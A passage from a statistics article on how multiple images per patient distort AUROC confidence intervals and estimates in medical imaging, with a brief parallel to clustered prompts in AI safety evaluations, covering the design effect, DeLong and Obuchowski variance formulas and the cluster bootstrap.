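# Correlated Test Items and Inflated AUROC: Unit-of-Analysis Errors in Medical Imaging and AI Safety Evaluations

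## Patients, images and the AUROC: what is being counted

A medical imaging classifier takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a score, with higher scores meaning the image is more likely to show the disease in question. Researchers usually summarise how well the scores separate the sick from the healthy with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), computed on a test set of images that should not have been used in training. Medical test sets tend to hold several images of each patient. For NIH ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest radiographs, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) lists a test set of 25,596 images from 2,797 patients, about nine per patient.

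A result on those images may rest on 25,596 observations, 2,797, or some number in between. Which number is right affects both the margin of error and what the AUROC measures. If the same patients also appear in the training data, the AUROC itself can be wrong. AI safety evaluations have the same problem, because their test prompts often come in related groups too.

### The AUROC as a comparison of pairs

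A hospital turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and calling every image that scores at or above it positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity (the share of diseased images called positive) against the false positive rate (the share of healthy images called positive) at every possible threshold. Scores that carry no information give a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and scores that perfectly separate diseased from healthy images give an area of 1.

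The area can also be interpreted without thresholds. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. Estimating it involves comparing every diseased case with every healthy case. A pair counts as 1 if the diseased case has the higher score, one half if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all pairs.

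Suppose three diseased cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy cases score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

| | Healthy, 0.6 | Healthy, 0.4 | Healthy, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or about 0.83. Measuring the area under the ROC curve for the same six scores gives the same answer. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change it.

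Hanley and McNeil's own example is larger but works the same way. One reader rated the CT images of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases formed 2,958 pairs, and the pairs scored a total of 2,642 points, for an area of 0.893. Each case appears in dozens of pairs, so the comparisons are not independent. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error allows for that, but the formula assumes that the 109 cases are independent. Hanley and McNeil refer to diseased "subjects" in the abstract and mostly to abnormal "images" in the text, which did no harm because each patient had only one rating.

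Whether we count images or patients matters a good deal in a test set like the one used in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues, 2026). Plus disease is a widening and twisting of the retinal blood vessels in premature infants, and doctors consider it when deciding whether to treat. The test set held 98 photographs, 51 of them labelled as plus disease, which makes 2,397 pairs of one positive and one negative image. But the photographs came from only eight infants, three with the disease and five without, which makes 15 such pairs of infants. The three affected infants contributed 30, 20 and 1 photographs, so 50 of the 51 positive images came from two infants.

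### Why one patient's images look alike

The most obvious reason two images of one patient are alike is that they show the same anatomy. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used each of five existing neural networks, none trained to identify people, to turn brain scans into lists of numbers. For every scan, they then found the most similar other scan in the dataset. With the network that matched scans best, the closest match came from the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. Follow-up visits were between two weeks and several years apart, but some people in the smaller dataset had up to 12 scans over 9 visits, so a few of those matches may pair scans from the same visit. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the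 biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.994.

Equipment also makes a patient's images alike. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) notes that scans pooled from several centres carry differences that come from the machine rather than the brain. "Site" here includes the scanner, its settings and the kind of people each centre recruits. Images of a patient who always goes to the same hospital share all of these. Images from one examination also show the disease at one stage, and they often share a label because of how labels are assigned. In the study of premature infants, ophthalmologists judged the whole set of photographs for a case, and each photograph received that label whether or not it showed the abnormal vessels.

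Some images are nearly identical. An MRI scan produces a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices differ little. Surgical video is more extreme, because a single patient yields thousands of dependent frames (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*). Public datasets do not always show which images come from the same patient. BRISC2025, a collection of 6,000 brain MRI slices examined in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has no patient identifiers.

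Similar images do not always get similar scores, though, and the AUROC is calculated from the scores. For the infant with 20 photographs, one of the networks that Kian Ara and colleagues tested gave probabilities of plus disease ranging from 0.015 to 0.892. Focus, camera angle and the visible part of the retina may vary between photographs. The correlation between results from the same patient should therefore be measured in each dataset, and there is a standard quantity for this.

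### From likeness to effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of items with a shared origin a cluster. In most of what follows, the cluster is a patient and the items are images. The unit of analysis is what a study counts as one independent observation. Of 51 imaging studies reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, 23 computed the AUROC over patients, 11 over lesions, and others over organs or segments of organs.

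The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the items in a cluster are. It is the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, which is the sum of the variance between and within clusters. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* gives this formula for patients grouped by doctor or practice. For images grouped by patient, an ICC of 0 means that two images of one patient are no more alike than images of two different patients, and an ICC of 1 means that images of the same patient are identical in whatever the study measures.

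How much does this cost? Take *k* patients with *m* images each, and record for every image some quantity with variance σ², for instance 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. If all the images were independent, the average over them would have variance σ² / (*km*). Within a patient they are not independent. The sum of one patient's *m* values has variance *m*σ² from the images taken singly, plus *m*(*m* − 1) × ICC × σ² from the way they move together. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of that patient's average, and dividing by *k* gives the variance over all patients. The result is σ² / (*km*) multiplied by a penalty known as the design effect:

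Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. With 100 patients, 10 images each and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. The true standard error is the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3, times the naive standard error, which is computed as if the images were independent. The effective sample size would be 1,000 with an ICC of 0 and 100, the number of patients, with an ICC of 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the same two limits for people surveyed in groups, and adds that measuring more than one person in a cluster has no advantage if everyone in it is identical.

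Collecting more images of the same patients soon adds little. At an ICC of 0.5, a hundred images from each of the 100 patients would raise the effective sample size from 182 to 198, and it could never exceed 200 however many images were added. A thousand patients with one image each would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

Researchers planning clinical trials have long used this calculation to set sample sizes. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* gives the example of a trial in which surgeons insert about ten electrodes per patient. With an assumed ICC of only 0.2, the design effect was 2.8, which raised the required sample from 32 electrodes per group to 90.

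The formula assumes clusters of equal size, but the eight infants had between 1 and 30 photographs each. It also applies only to simple averages such as accuracy. The AUROC is an average over pairs, so it needs its own variance formula, and the effect of clustering can differ between measures on the same images. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the gap between patient groups that chance alone would produce, once by resampling whole patients and once by treating images as independent. Across their chest X-ray classifiers, the median ratio of the patient-based gap to the image-based gap was 1.18 for AUROC and 2.10 for the false positive rate.

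### Three separate errors

Grouped images can lead to three errors, and a study can make any one of them without the others. Reinke and colleagues, who catalogued pitfalls in surgical AI with 92 experts, list them separately: dependent samples in the test set, averages that give too much weight to patients with long procedures, and poor splitting of the data.

**Treating images as independent when computing uncertainty** makes a result look more precise than it is, but it does not raise the AUROC. If every patient in the earlier example had ten identical images, each of the six scores would appear ten times. The 900 pairs would earn 750 points, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. A standard error that treated the images as independent would fall to less than a third of its former value, although the extra images add no information. The same holds when the images are merely similar, because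 correlation between the quantities being averaged increases the spread of their average without changing its expected value.

The loss of precision can be large. Reinke and colleagues computed confidence intervals for surgical video algorithms by resampling single frames, and again by resampling whole videos and then frames within them. Resampling videos first made the intervals a median of 2.3 times wider for one measure of outlining instruments, and 13.3 times wider for one measure of recognising surgical actions. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often researchers would find differences between groups that were due only to chance. They shuffled patients' recorded race at random and tested for differences in AUROC at the 5% level. They found a difference in 6.2% of tests when they resampled patients, and in 13.3% when they counted images. When they counted images to compare false positive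 rates, they found a difference about half the time.

**Reporting an image-level figure as if it described patients.** This error can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. An image-level AUROC gives a patient with 30 images thirty times the weight of a patient with one, which can raise or lower the figure. When Kian Ara and colleagues gave every infant equal weight, the AUROC fell for all five networks they tested, from 0.929 to 0.905 for one and from 0.869 to 0.787 for another. The first network's results show why. The affected infant with 30 photographs was an easy case, with 28 of them scoring above the threshold of 0.5, compared with only 5 of 20 for the second affected infant and none for the third, who had a single photograph. If the most photographed infant had been the hard case, equal weights would probably have raised the AUROC.

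Reducing each patient's images to one verdict changes the question further. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* describes a smartphone-video study in which sensitivity was 76.7% per frame and 93.3% per patient. A child with many frames has many chances to test positive, which raises sensitivity but also produces more false positives. Patient-level specificity was 55.2%, so nearly half of the children without the disease would have been flagged. Neither unit is right in general. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) advises choosing the level of reporting to match the clinical decision. Deciding whether to refer a child therefore requires per-patient figures.

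**Splitting training and test data by image.** If a researcher shuffles all the images and sets some aside for testing, most patients with several images will have some in both the training and test sets. Brain scans and chest X-rays are distinctive enough to identify people, and a patient's images often share a label. A network can therefore score well by matching a test image to a training image of the same person and repeating the label, which doesn't work for new patients. This leakage can raise the AUROC itself, and a larger test set split the same way will not reveal it. Near-duplicate images have a similar effect. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher when the training data included near-duplicates of test slices.

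Avoiding one of these errors does not prevent the others. For their main result, Kian Ara and colleagues kept all of each infant's photographs on one side of the split, but the AUROC of 0.929 is still calculated over photographs rather than infants. When they resampled whole infants, the interval ran from 0.752 to 0.999, and they treat even this interval as exploratory because there were only eight infants. Imprecision alone does not inflate an estimate, but trying many models on the same few patients and reporting only the luckiest result does.

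### Prompts that share a template, a source or an author

Tests of language models have a similar structure. A safety team may fill one template with fifty different requests, take hundreds of prompts from one source, or have a few authors write dozens each. A model that mishandles one prompt in such a group will often mishandle the others, so the template, source or author corresponds to the patient. The statistical literature on model evaluation has begun to treat the problem this way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that the usual standard error is wrong when questions come in groups, and adopts a clustered version from the social sciences. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the same design effect and credits it to the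 survey statistician Leslie Kish.

Which errors carry over depends on the kind of evaluation. In a safety benchmark, evaluators send prompts to a finished model and grade its answers. They train nothing, so they can't split the data wrongly, although the prompts may have entered the model's training data some other way. The score is often a simple rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, so the risks are a margin of error that is too small and a total dominated by a few large templates. Developers train a safety classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, commonly using one part of a collection and holding back the rest for testing, so all three errors are possible. If most of the harmful prompts come from one source and most of the harmless ones from another, the classifier can reach a high AUROC by recognising the source, much as an imaging network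 can by recognising the patient.

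## Why correlated test images make the margin of error too small

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on one image from each of 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients and finds an AUROC of 0.80. Someone then copies every image nine times, so the test set holds 1,000 images, ten identical ones for each patient. As in the smaller example earlier, the AUROC does not change, and the margin of error should not change either.

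The usual formula gives a different answer. For an AUROC of *A*, measured on *M* diseased and *N* healthy images, Hanley and McNeil give the variance as

Variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*M* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*MN*)

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen diseased images both outrank one healthy image, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one diseased image outranks two healthy ones. Researchers can estimate both from the data, or calculate them from the AUROC alone if they assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. Under that assumption, *Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*). *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) lists these formulas alongside several alternatives.

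At an AUROC of 0.80 these come to 0.667 and 0.711. With 50 images in each class, the standard error is about 0.045 and the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.71 to 0.89. With 500 in each class, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.77 to 0.83. If the hospital had decided to buy only a classifier with an AUROC above 0.75, this one would seem to qualify because the whole second interval is above 0.75, even though the copied images add no new patients.

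The standard error has shrunk by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, because the design effect for ten identical images is ten. Real images of one patient are usually similar rather than identical, so the standard error is normally understated by less than this. The size of the understatement depends on how strongly the scores are correlated and, less obviously, on whether a patient's images all have the same label. A variance formula that starts from single images helps show why.

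### A share for every image

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published such a formula in 1988. Their method gives each diseased image the share of healthy images that it outscores, with ties counted as half, and each healthy image the share of diseased images that outscore it. For the six cases used earlier to illustrate the AUROC, the shares are as follows:

| Image and score | Share of the other class ranked correctly | Difference from the AUROC of 0.83 |
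|---|---|---|
| Diseased, 0.9 | 1 | +0.17 |
| Diseased, 0.7 | 1 | +0.17 |
| Diseased, 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Healthy, 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Healthy, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Healthy, 0.2 | 1 | +0.17 |

The diseased shares average 0.83 and so do the healthy shares, because both averages run over the same nine pairs. Chance affects the estimate through the particular diseased images in the test set and through the particular healthy ones. If all the images are independent, the two contributions to the variance simply add up:

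Variance = *S*₁₀ / *M* + *S*₀₁ / *N*

*S*₁₀ is the sample variance of the diseased shares and *S*₀₁ that of the healthy shares. In the example they are 0.083 and 0.028, which gives a variance of 0.037 and a standard error of 0.19.

Unlike the exponential shortcut, this method needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, but it does need independent images. Using ten copies of each of the six images would leave every share unchanged and lower *S*₁₀ and *S*₀₁ only a little. The formula would then divide them by 30 instead of 3, so the standard error would drop from 0.19 to 0.05. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) makes the same objection to the ordinary Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses the same comparison of pairs. It calls the test's inferences invalid when a study takes several locations from each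 patient and treats the location as the unit of sampling.

### Adding up the shares by patient

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data* (1997), Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to patients with several images. The idea is to add up the differences in the right-hand column of the table patient by patient before squaring them. For each patient, let *D* be the sum of the differences for that patient's diseased images and *H* the sum for the healthy ones. The patient then pulls the estimated AUROC up or down by about *D*/*M* + *H*/*N*. Since patients are independent of one another, the variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of the squares of these pulls, and each square has three parts: *D*²/*M*², *H*²/*N*² and 2*DH*/(*MN*). With corrections for small samples, that is Obuchowski's formula:

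Variance = *S*₁₀ / *M* + *S*₀₁ / *N* + 2*S*₁₁ / (*MN*)

The R function *doAUCcluster*, part of the package mitoticFigureCounts, implements it with these definitions, where *I* is the number of patients, *I*₁₀ the number with at least one diseased image and *I*₀₁ the number with at least one healthy image:

- *S*₁₀ = *I*₁₀ / [(*I*₁₀ − 1)*M*] × the sum of *D*² over patients
- *S*₀₁ = *I*₀₁ / [(*I*₀₁ − 1)*N*] × the sum of *H*² over patients
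- *S*₁₁ = *I* / (*I* − 1) × the sum of *D* × *H* over patients

When patients have only one image each, either *D* or *H* is zero for each patient, so *S*₁₁ is zero and the formula reduces to DeLong's.

The correction for clustering adds up each patient's differences before squaring. If a patient has two diseased images with differences *a* and *b*, then *D*² equals *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. DeLong's method counts only *a*² + *b*² and omits 2*ab*, which is positive when both images rank well or both rank badly, as similar images tend to. With ten identical copies of each image, *D*² and *M*² both become a hundred times as large and cancel, so the standard error for the six cases stays at 0.19 however many times the images are copied.

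Obuchowski's simulations also showed that statistical tests that assume independence find differences too often when a patient's results are correlated. The new method worked with many kinds of correlation, both between test results and between the true disease states of a patient's images. It works for continuous scores and for ratings on a short scale.

### Sixty-five arteries from 36 patients

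Obuchowski's worked example uses magnetic resonance angiography, a type of MRI scan that shows blood vessels. Two readers scored the left and right arteries of 36 patients for significant disease. Of the 65 arteries, 29 were diseased and 36 were healthy. The diseased arteries came from 23 patients and the healthy ones from 27, so 14 patients must have had one of each. Reader 1 gave the first patient's arteries, both diseased, scores of 87 and 79. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces the example's calculation with every intermediate figure.

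Reader 1's AUROC was 0.984, with *S*₁₀ = 0.001315, *S*₀₁ = 0.002238 and *S*₁₁ = 0.005179. Reader 2's was 0.985. The three parts of each variance, in millionths, are:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *S*₁₀ / *M* (diseased arteries) | 45.3 | 32.0 |
| *S*₀₁ / *N* (healthy arteries) | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| 2*S*₁₁ / (*MN*) (both in one patient) | 9.9 | −1.0 |
| Variance | 117.4 | 93.8 |
| Standard error | 0.0108 | 0.0097 |

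For reader 1, *S*₁₁ is the largest of the three quantities, but it contributes only about 8% of the variance because the formula divides it by half of 29 × 36. For reader 2, *S*₁₁ is slightly negative.

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of reader 1's AUROC runs from 0.9625 to 1.005, but an AUROC can't be higher than 1. The interval passes 1 because it is symmetric and the estimate is close to 1, not because of clustering. A common remedy is to build the interval on the logit scale, where *A* becomes ln[*A* / (1 − *A*)] and can take any value. The standard error on that scale is the original one divided by *A*(1 − *A*), which gives about 0.68 here. The logit of 0.984 is about 4.10, so the limits are 2.78 and 5.42, which convert back to 0.941 and 0.996. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) does the same with the probit, a similar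 transformation based on the normal distribution. On reader 1's figures it would give 0.947 to 0.996. Both intervals extend further below the estimate than above it, as they should for an AUROC so close to 1.

### When ignoring patients makes the interval too wide

Reader 2's negative *S*₁₁ points to an exception. In most of the examples so far, each patient's images have been either all diseased or all healthy. When one patient has both kinds, *D* and *H* can offset each other.

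Suppose some patients get high scores on all their images, perhaps because of their anatomy or the scanner. Their diseased images rank well because they outscore most healthy images, but their healthy images rank badly because they score high too. *D* is then positive and *H* negative, so the product is negative and each patient's effect on the AUROC largely cancels out. A formula that treats the images as independent does not account for this cancellation and overstates the uncertainty.

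The six cases from earlier show how much this can matter. Let them come from three patients with one diseased and one healthy image each. The AUROC is 0.83 however the images are paired up, but the standard error is not the same:

| Which images share a patient (diseased with healthy) | *S*₁₁ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with 0.6, 0.7 with 0.4, 0.4 with 0.2 | −0.125 | 0.10 |
| None (six separate patients) | 0 | 0.19 |
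| 0.9 with 0.2, 0.7 with 0.4, 0.4 with 0.6 | +0.125 | 0.25 |

In the top row the scores rise and fall together, and the naive standard error is twice as large as it should be. In the bottom row the classifier separates the two images widely in one patient and gets them the wrong way round in another. Some patients are then easy and others hard, so the naive standard error is too small. (Three patients are far too few for a trustworthy standard error, but the arithmetic is the same with three hundred.)

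Suppose a classifier performs close to chance, and the ranks of any two images from the same patient have correlation ρ. If each patient has equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, the true variance of the AUROC is (1 − ρ) times the naive variance, which treats images as independent. If each patient instead has *m* images with the same label, the true variance is [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] times the naive variance, a factor known as the design effect. A positive correlation therefore makes the naive margin of error too large in the first case and too small in the second.

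If each image's label is assigned by chance, regardless of the patient, the two effects roughly cancel. Simulations by Bay and colleagues happen to show this. They generated families of two or three people with two measurements each, such as two eyes, and made the scores very similar within a person (ICC of 0.80), but assigned disease to each eye independently. DeLong's method does not account for families or people, yet with 50 or 100 families its 95% intervals contained the true AUROC in 94.2% to 94.8% of simulated studies. A high ICC in the scores is therefore not enough by itself to make the naive interval too narrow.

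In medical imaging, a patient's images often share a label, which makes the naive interval too narrow. Bay and colleagues found this in real data on macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age. Their data covered 1,396 eyes from 741 patients in 325 families, and the AUROC for predicting which eyes would get worse was 0.88. Treating eyes as independent gave an interval of 0.85 to 0.90. Obuchowski's method with patients as clusters gave 0.85 to 0.91, and a method that also allowed for families gave 0.82 to 0.92. Most of the added width came from allowing for families, which an analysis by patient alone would have missed.

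### Resampling whole patients

The bootstrap reaches a similar answer without a variance formula. It imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. In the version for clustered data, the cluster bootstrap, the thing drawn is the patient:

1. From the *K* patients in the test set, draw *K* at random with replacement. Some patients come up twice or more, and in a large test set about 37% do not come up at all.
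2. Take all the images of each drawn patient, as many times as the patient came up. The total number of images can vary from one draw to the next.
3. Compute the AUROC on the resulting set.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the AUROCs is the confidence interval, and their standard deviation is the standard error.

Copied images don't shrink the margin of error here, because a patient's ten copies are always drawn or left out together. Each resampled AUROC therefore equals the one the same patients would give with one image each. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws images one at a time, would treat the 1,000 copies as independent. The ends of the interval also stay between 0 and 1, since every resampled AUROC does.

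Rutter (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, refines this method by drawing patients with any disease separately from those with none. Each group then stays the same size in every resample, as in a study that recruits fixed numbers of both. Rutter says about 100 resamples are enough for a standard error, but an interval read off the percentiles needs at least 1,000. If the analysis includes fitting a model, researchers can also refit it in every resample. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours*, a study of women who sometimes had more than one tumour, resampled whole patients 1,000 times and refitted its model each time.

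How badly does the ordinary bootstrap do? Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated 100 pigs with six blood tests each, 40 of them never exposed to a virus and 60 exposed. The true AUROC was 0.91. They varied how much of the spread in results lay between pigs, built 2,000 datasets for each setting, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. When all six samples from a pig had the same status, the results were:

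| ICC of the test results | Single samples drawn | Whole pigs drawn | Pigs drawn, then samples within each pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.45 | 75.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 0.98 | 55.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

At an ICC of 0.98, the six samples from each pig are nearly identical, and a 95% interval misses the true value nearly half the time. Drawing whole pigs instead of individual samples fixes this. At an ICC of 0.02, it hardly matters which is drawn. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025), which covers curves related to the ROC curve, likewise found that mild correlation within a patient had little effect on coverage, so clustering is a concern when it is moderate or strong.

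Pang and colleagues also simulated exposed pigs that gave one sample before exposure and five after it. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage at an ICC of 0.45 was then 82% instead of 75%, as expected when some of the pigs' individual effects cancel. In their real data, which had 364 samples from 72 pigs, many of which also went from unexposed to exposed, the cluster interval was even slightly narrower than the ordinary one (0.0405 wide against 0.0421). This is harder to explain, because the simulation took its variances from these same pigs and gave cluster intervals nearly one and a half times as wide as the ordinary ones. The simulation's model evidently leaves out something about the real animals.

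The right-hand column of the table shows a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples pigs and then resamples within each pig. Its intervals contain the true value too often when the samples are nearly independent, because variation within a pig is counted twice, once through the choice of pigs and once through the choice of samples. For a simple average, this can widen an interval by a factor of up to 1.4. Reinke and colleagues used this two-stage method for surgical video, but double counting could explain only part of the widening they found.

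Researchers have to specify the cluster bootstrap, because common software may not use it. Pang and colleagues point out that pROC, an R package for ROC analysis with more than 6,500 citations, resamples single observations rather than whole clusters.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

Researchers who compare two classifiers usually test both on the same images. The two AUROCs are then correlated, because a test set with many easy patients raises both. Cleveland Clinic's *How to Use CLUSTERBI.FOR*, the manual of an old program for such comparisons, gives the example of patients who have two kinds of scan of both breasts. The analysis has to account for correlation between the two scans and between the two breasts.

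Obuchowski's method does this with a covariance, which it builds in the same way as the variance but multiplies each patient's pull on one AUROC by the same patient's pull on the other:

Variance of the difference = variance of AUROC 1 + variance of AUROC 2 − 2 × covariance

The difference between the two angiography readers was 0.0014, with a standard error of 0.0066 and a 95% interval from −0.0115 to 0.0143. If each reader had scored a separate group of patients, the standard error would have been about 0.0145, more than twice as large. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap loses the precision gained by having both readers score the same patients.

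To bootstrap the difference between two AUROCs, researchers draw a random sample of the patients, compute both AUROCs on that sample, record the difference, and repeat. Rutter applied this to a study of 96 patients with blocked leg arteries, in which radiologists rated up to 15 vessel segments per patient on two kinds of angiogram, one made with injected contrast and one with MRI. For spotting segments with little or no narrowing, the AUROCs were 0.879 and 0.874, a difference of 0.005 with an interval from −0.035 to 0.044. Resampling has a larger advantage over the formula when several readers each judge several scans of each patient, because the formula needs a new term for every source of correlation.

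Ignoring the correlation within patients makes a comparison find differences too often, while ignoring the pairing makes it find them too rarely. In *Methods for Diagnostic Performance Comparison with Correlated Data*, Ye measured both effects at the US Food and Drug Administration, using sensitivity instead of AUROC. The simulations had 50 patients with five measurements each per diagnostic test, and the significance test was meant to have a false-positive rate of 2.5%. An analysis that ignored both correlations had a rate of 14% when measurements within a patient were strongly correlated (0.8) and the two diagnostic tests were unrelated. The rate fell to 0.36% when the diagnostic tests were strongly correlated (0.8) and a patient's measurements only weakly (0.2). When both correlations were 0.8, the two errors nearly cancelled and the rate was 2.3%. Resampling whole patients kept the rate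 between 2.7% and 3.0% in all these settings. It also detected real differences more often in the setting where Ye tested this, finding one modest difference 53% of the time instead of 43%.

Two ROC curves can have the same area and still cross, with one classifier better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. In screening, where most people are healthy, only the low rates may matter. Tang and colleagues therefore derived variances for weighted and partial areas under the curve for data with several measurements per patient. Li and Zhou (2008) extended the comparison to whole curves from clustered or repeated measurements. Their method puts a confidence band around the difference between two curves and gives a confidence interval for the range of specificities at which one test is more sensitive than the other. They applied it to clustered data from a glaucoma study.

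### Too few patients

Obuchowski's formula and the cluster bootstrap are both approximations that improve as the number of patients grows, and adding images per patient doesn't make up for having too few patients. Rutter tested both methods on differences between two AUROCs, with ratings on a five-point scale and true AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85. With 100 patients and four body sites each, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true difference 93.4% to 93.9% of the time, and the bootstrap did about as well. Increasing the number of sites per patient to 15 did not improve the formula's coverage, which was 93.2% to 93.6%. With 500 patients and four sites each, coverage was close to 95% for both methods.

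These figures are a little worse than the ones Obuchowski reported. Rutter attributes this partly to the five-point scale, which produces many ties, whereas Obuchowski simulated scores from 0 to 100. Disease was also rarer in Rutter's smallest simulations, at 25% of sites instead of 50%. In the simulations by Bay and colleagues, intervals from Obuchowski's method contained the true AUROC about 93.4% of the time with 20 families, as did those from a bootstrap in the one setting where they tried it. So the shortfall in coverage is small with 20 clusters or more, at least for middling AUROCs.

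Many imaging studies have few patients with the disease. The retinal study by Kian Ara and colleagues had only three infants with plus disease. If a bootstrap draws eight infants with replacement from all eight, about 2% of the resamples contain no affected infant, and the AUROC cannot be calculated. If it instead draws three with replacement from the three affected infants, there are only ten possible combinations, and 30% of the draws omit the infant who supplied most of the positive photographs. The resampled AUROCs then jump between a few values depending on which infants are drawn, and on average they vary too little. For a simple average over three equally sized clusters, the bootstrap variance is typically only two-thirds of the true variance. Obuchowski's formula corrects for this with factors such as *I*₁₀ / (*I*₁₀ − 1), but it still has to estimate the spread among affected infants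 from three of them, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for the error in that estimate.

Neither the formula nor the bootstrap can account for a kind of patient that is absent from the test set. This is clearest when a classifier ranks every pair correctly. Every share is then 1, so *D* and *H* are zero for all patients and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUROC of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, whether the test set has eight patients or eight thousand.

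## Why image-level and patient-level AUROC differ

Obuchowski's formula and the cluster bootstrap correct the margin of error around an AUROC but do not change the AUROC itself. If a hospital wants to know how well a classifier identifies sick patients, an AUROC over images may be the wrong measure even if its margin of error is correct. The same scores can give a higher or lower AUROC depending on which images the researchers compare, how much weight they give each patient and how they combine a patient's images. This can happen even when no patient appears in both the training and test data.

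### Pairs within a patient and pairs between patients

An image-level AUROC compares every diseased image with every healthy one. Some of these pairs come from a single patient, such as a diseased left artery and a healthy right one. The rest come from two different patients. The AUROC is the average of the two kinds, weighted by the number of pairs:

Image-level AUROC = *w* × within-patient AUROC + (1 − *w*) × between-patient AUROC

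A patient with three diseased images and two healthy ones has 3 × 2 = 6 within-patient pairs. *w* is the sum of these products over all patients, divided by the total number of pairs.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a more detailed version for credit and fraud models, with a separate term for every pair of groups. Their example has six cases in two groups, which can stand for the images of two patients:

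| | Diseased images | Healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Patient B | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |

Each patient supplies two within-patient pairs. The classifier ranks both of patient A's pairs correctly but only one of patient B's, so the within-patient AUROC is 3/4. It ranks all five between-patient pairs correctly. The image-level AUROC is therefore 4/9 × 0.75 + 5/9 × 1 = 8/9, or about 0.89, even though the classifier performs no better than chance within patient B.

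In this tiny example, both images come from the same patient in 44% of the pairs, but in a real test set the share is usually far smaller. If *K* patients all have the same number of diseased images and the same number of healthy ones, *w* is 1/*K*, so it is 1% with 100 patients. If each patient's images all have the same label, *w* is zero.

The angiography data in Cleveland Clinic's example fall between these cases. They contain 1,044 pairs of a diseased and a healthy artery, but only 14 of these (1.3%) lie within a patient, one for each patient with an artery of each kind. Reader 1's AUROC of 0.984 corresponds to 1,027 points out of 1,044, and the 17 lost points could include all 14 from the within-patient pairs or none of them. A surgeon who knows that one of a patient's two arteries is diseased therefore learns almost nothing from the published AUROC about whether this reader can tell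 which one.

The within-patient AUROC is the right measure for that question, but 14 pairs give an imprecise estimate of it. If the reader ranked 12 of them correctly, the estimate would be 0.86, with a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.96.

### What a gap between the two can mean

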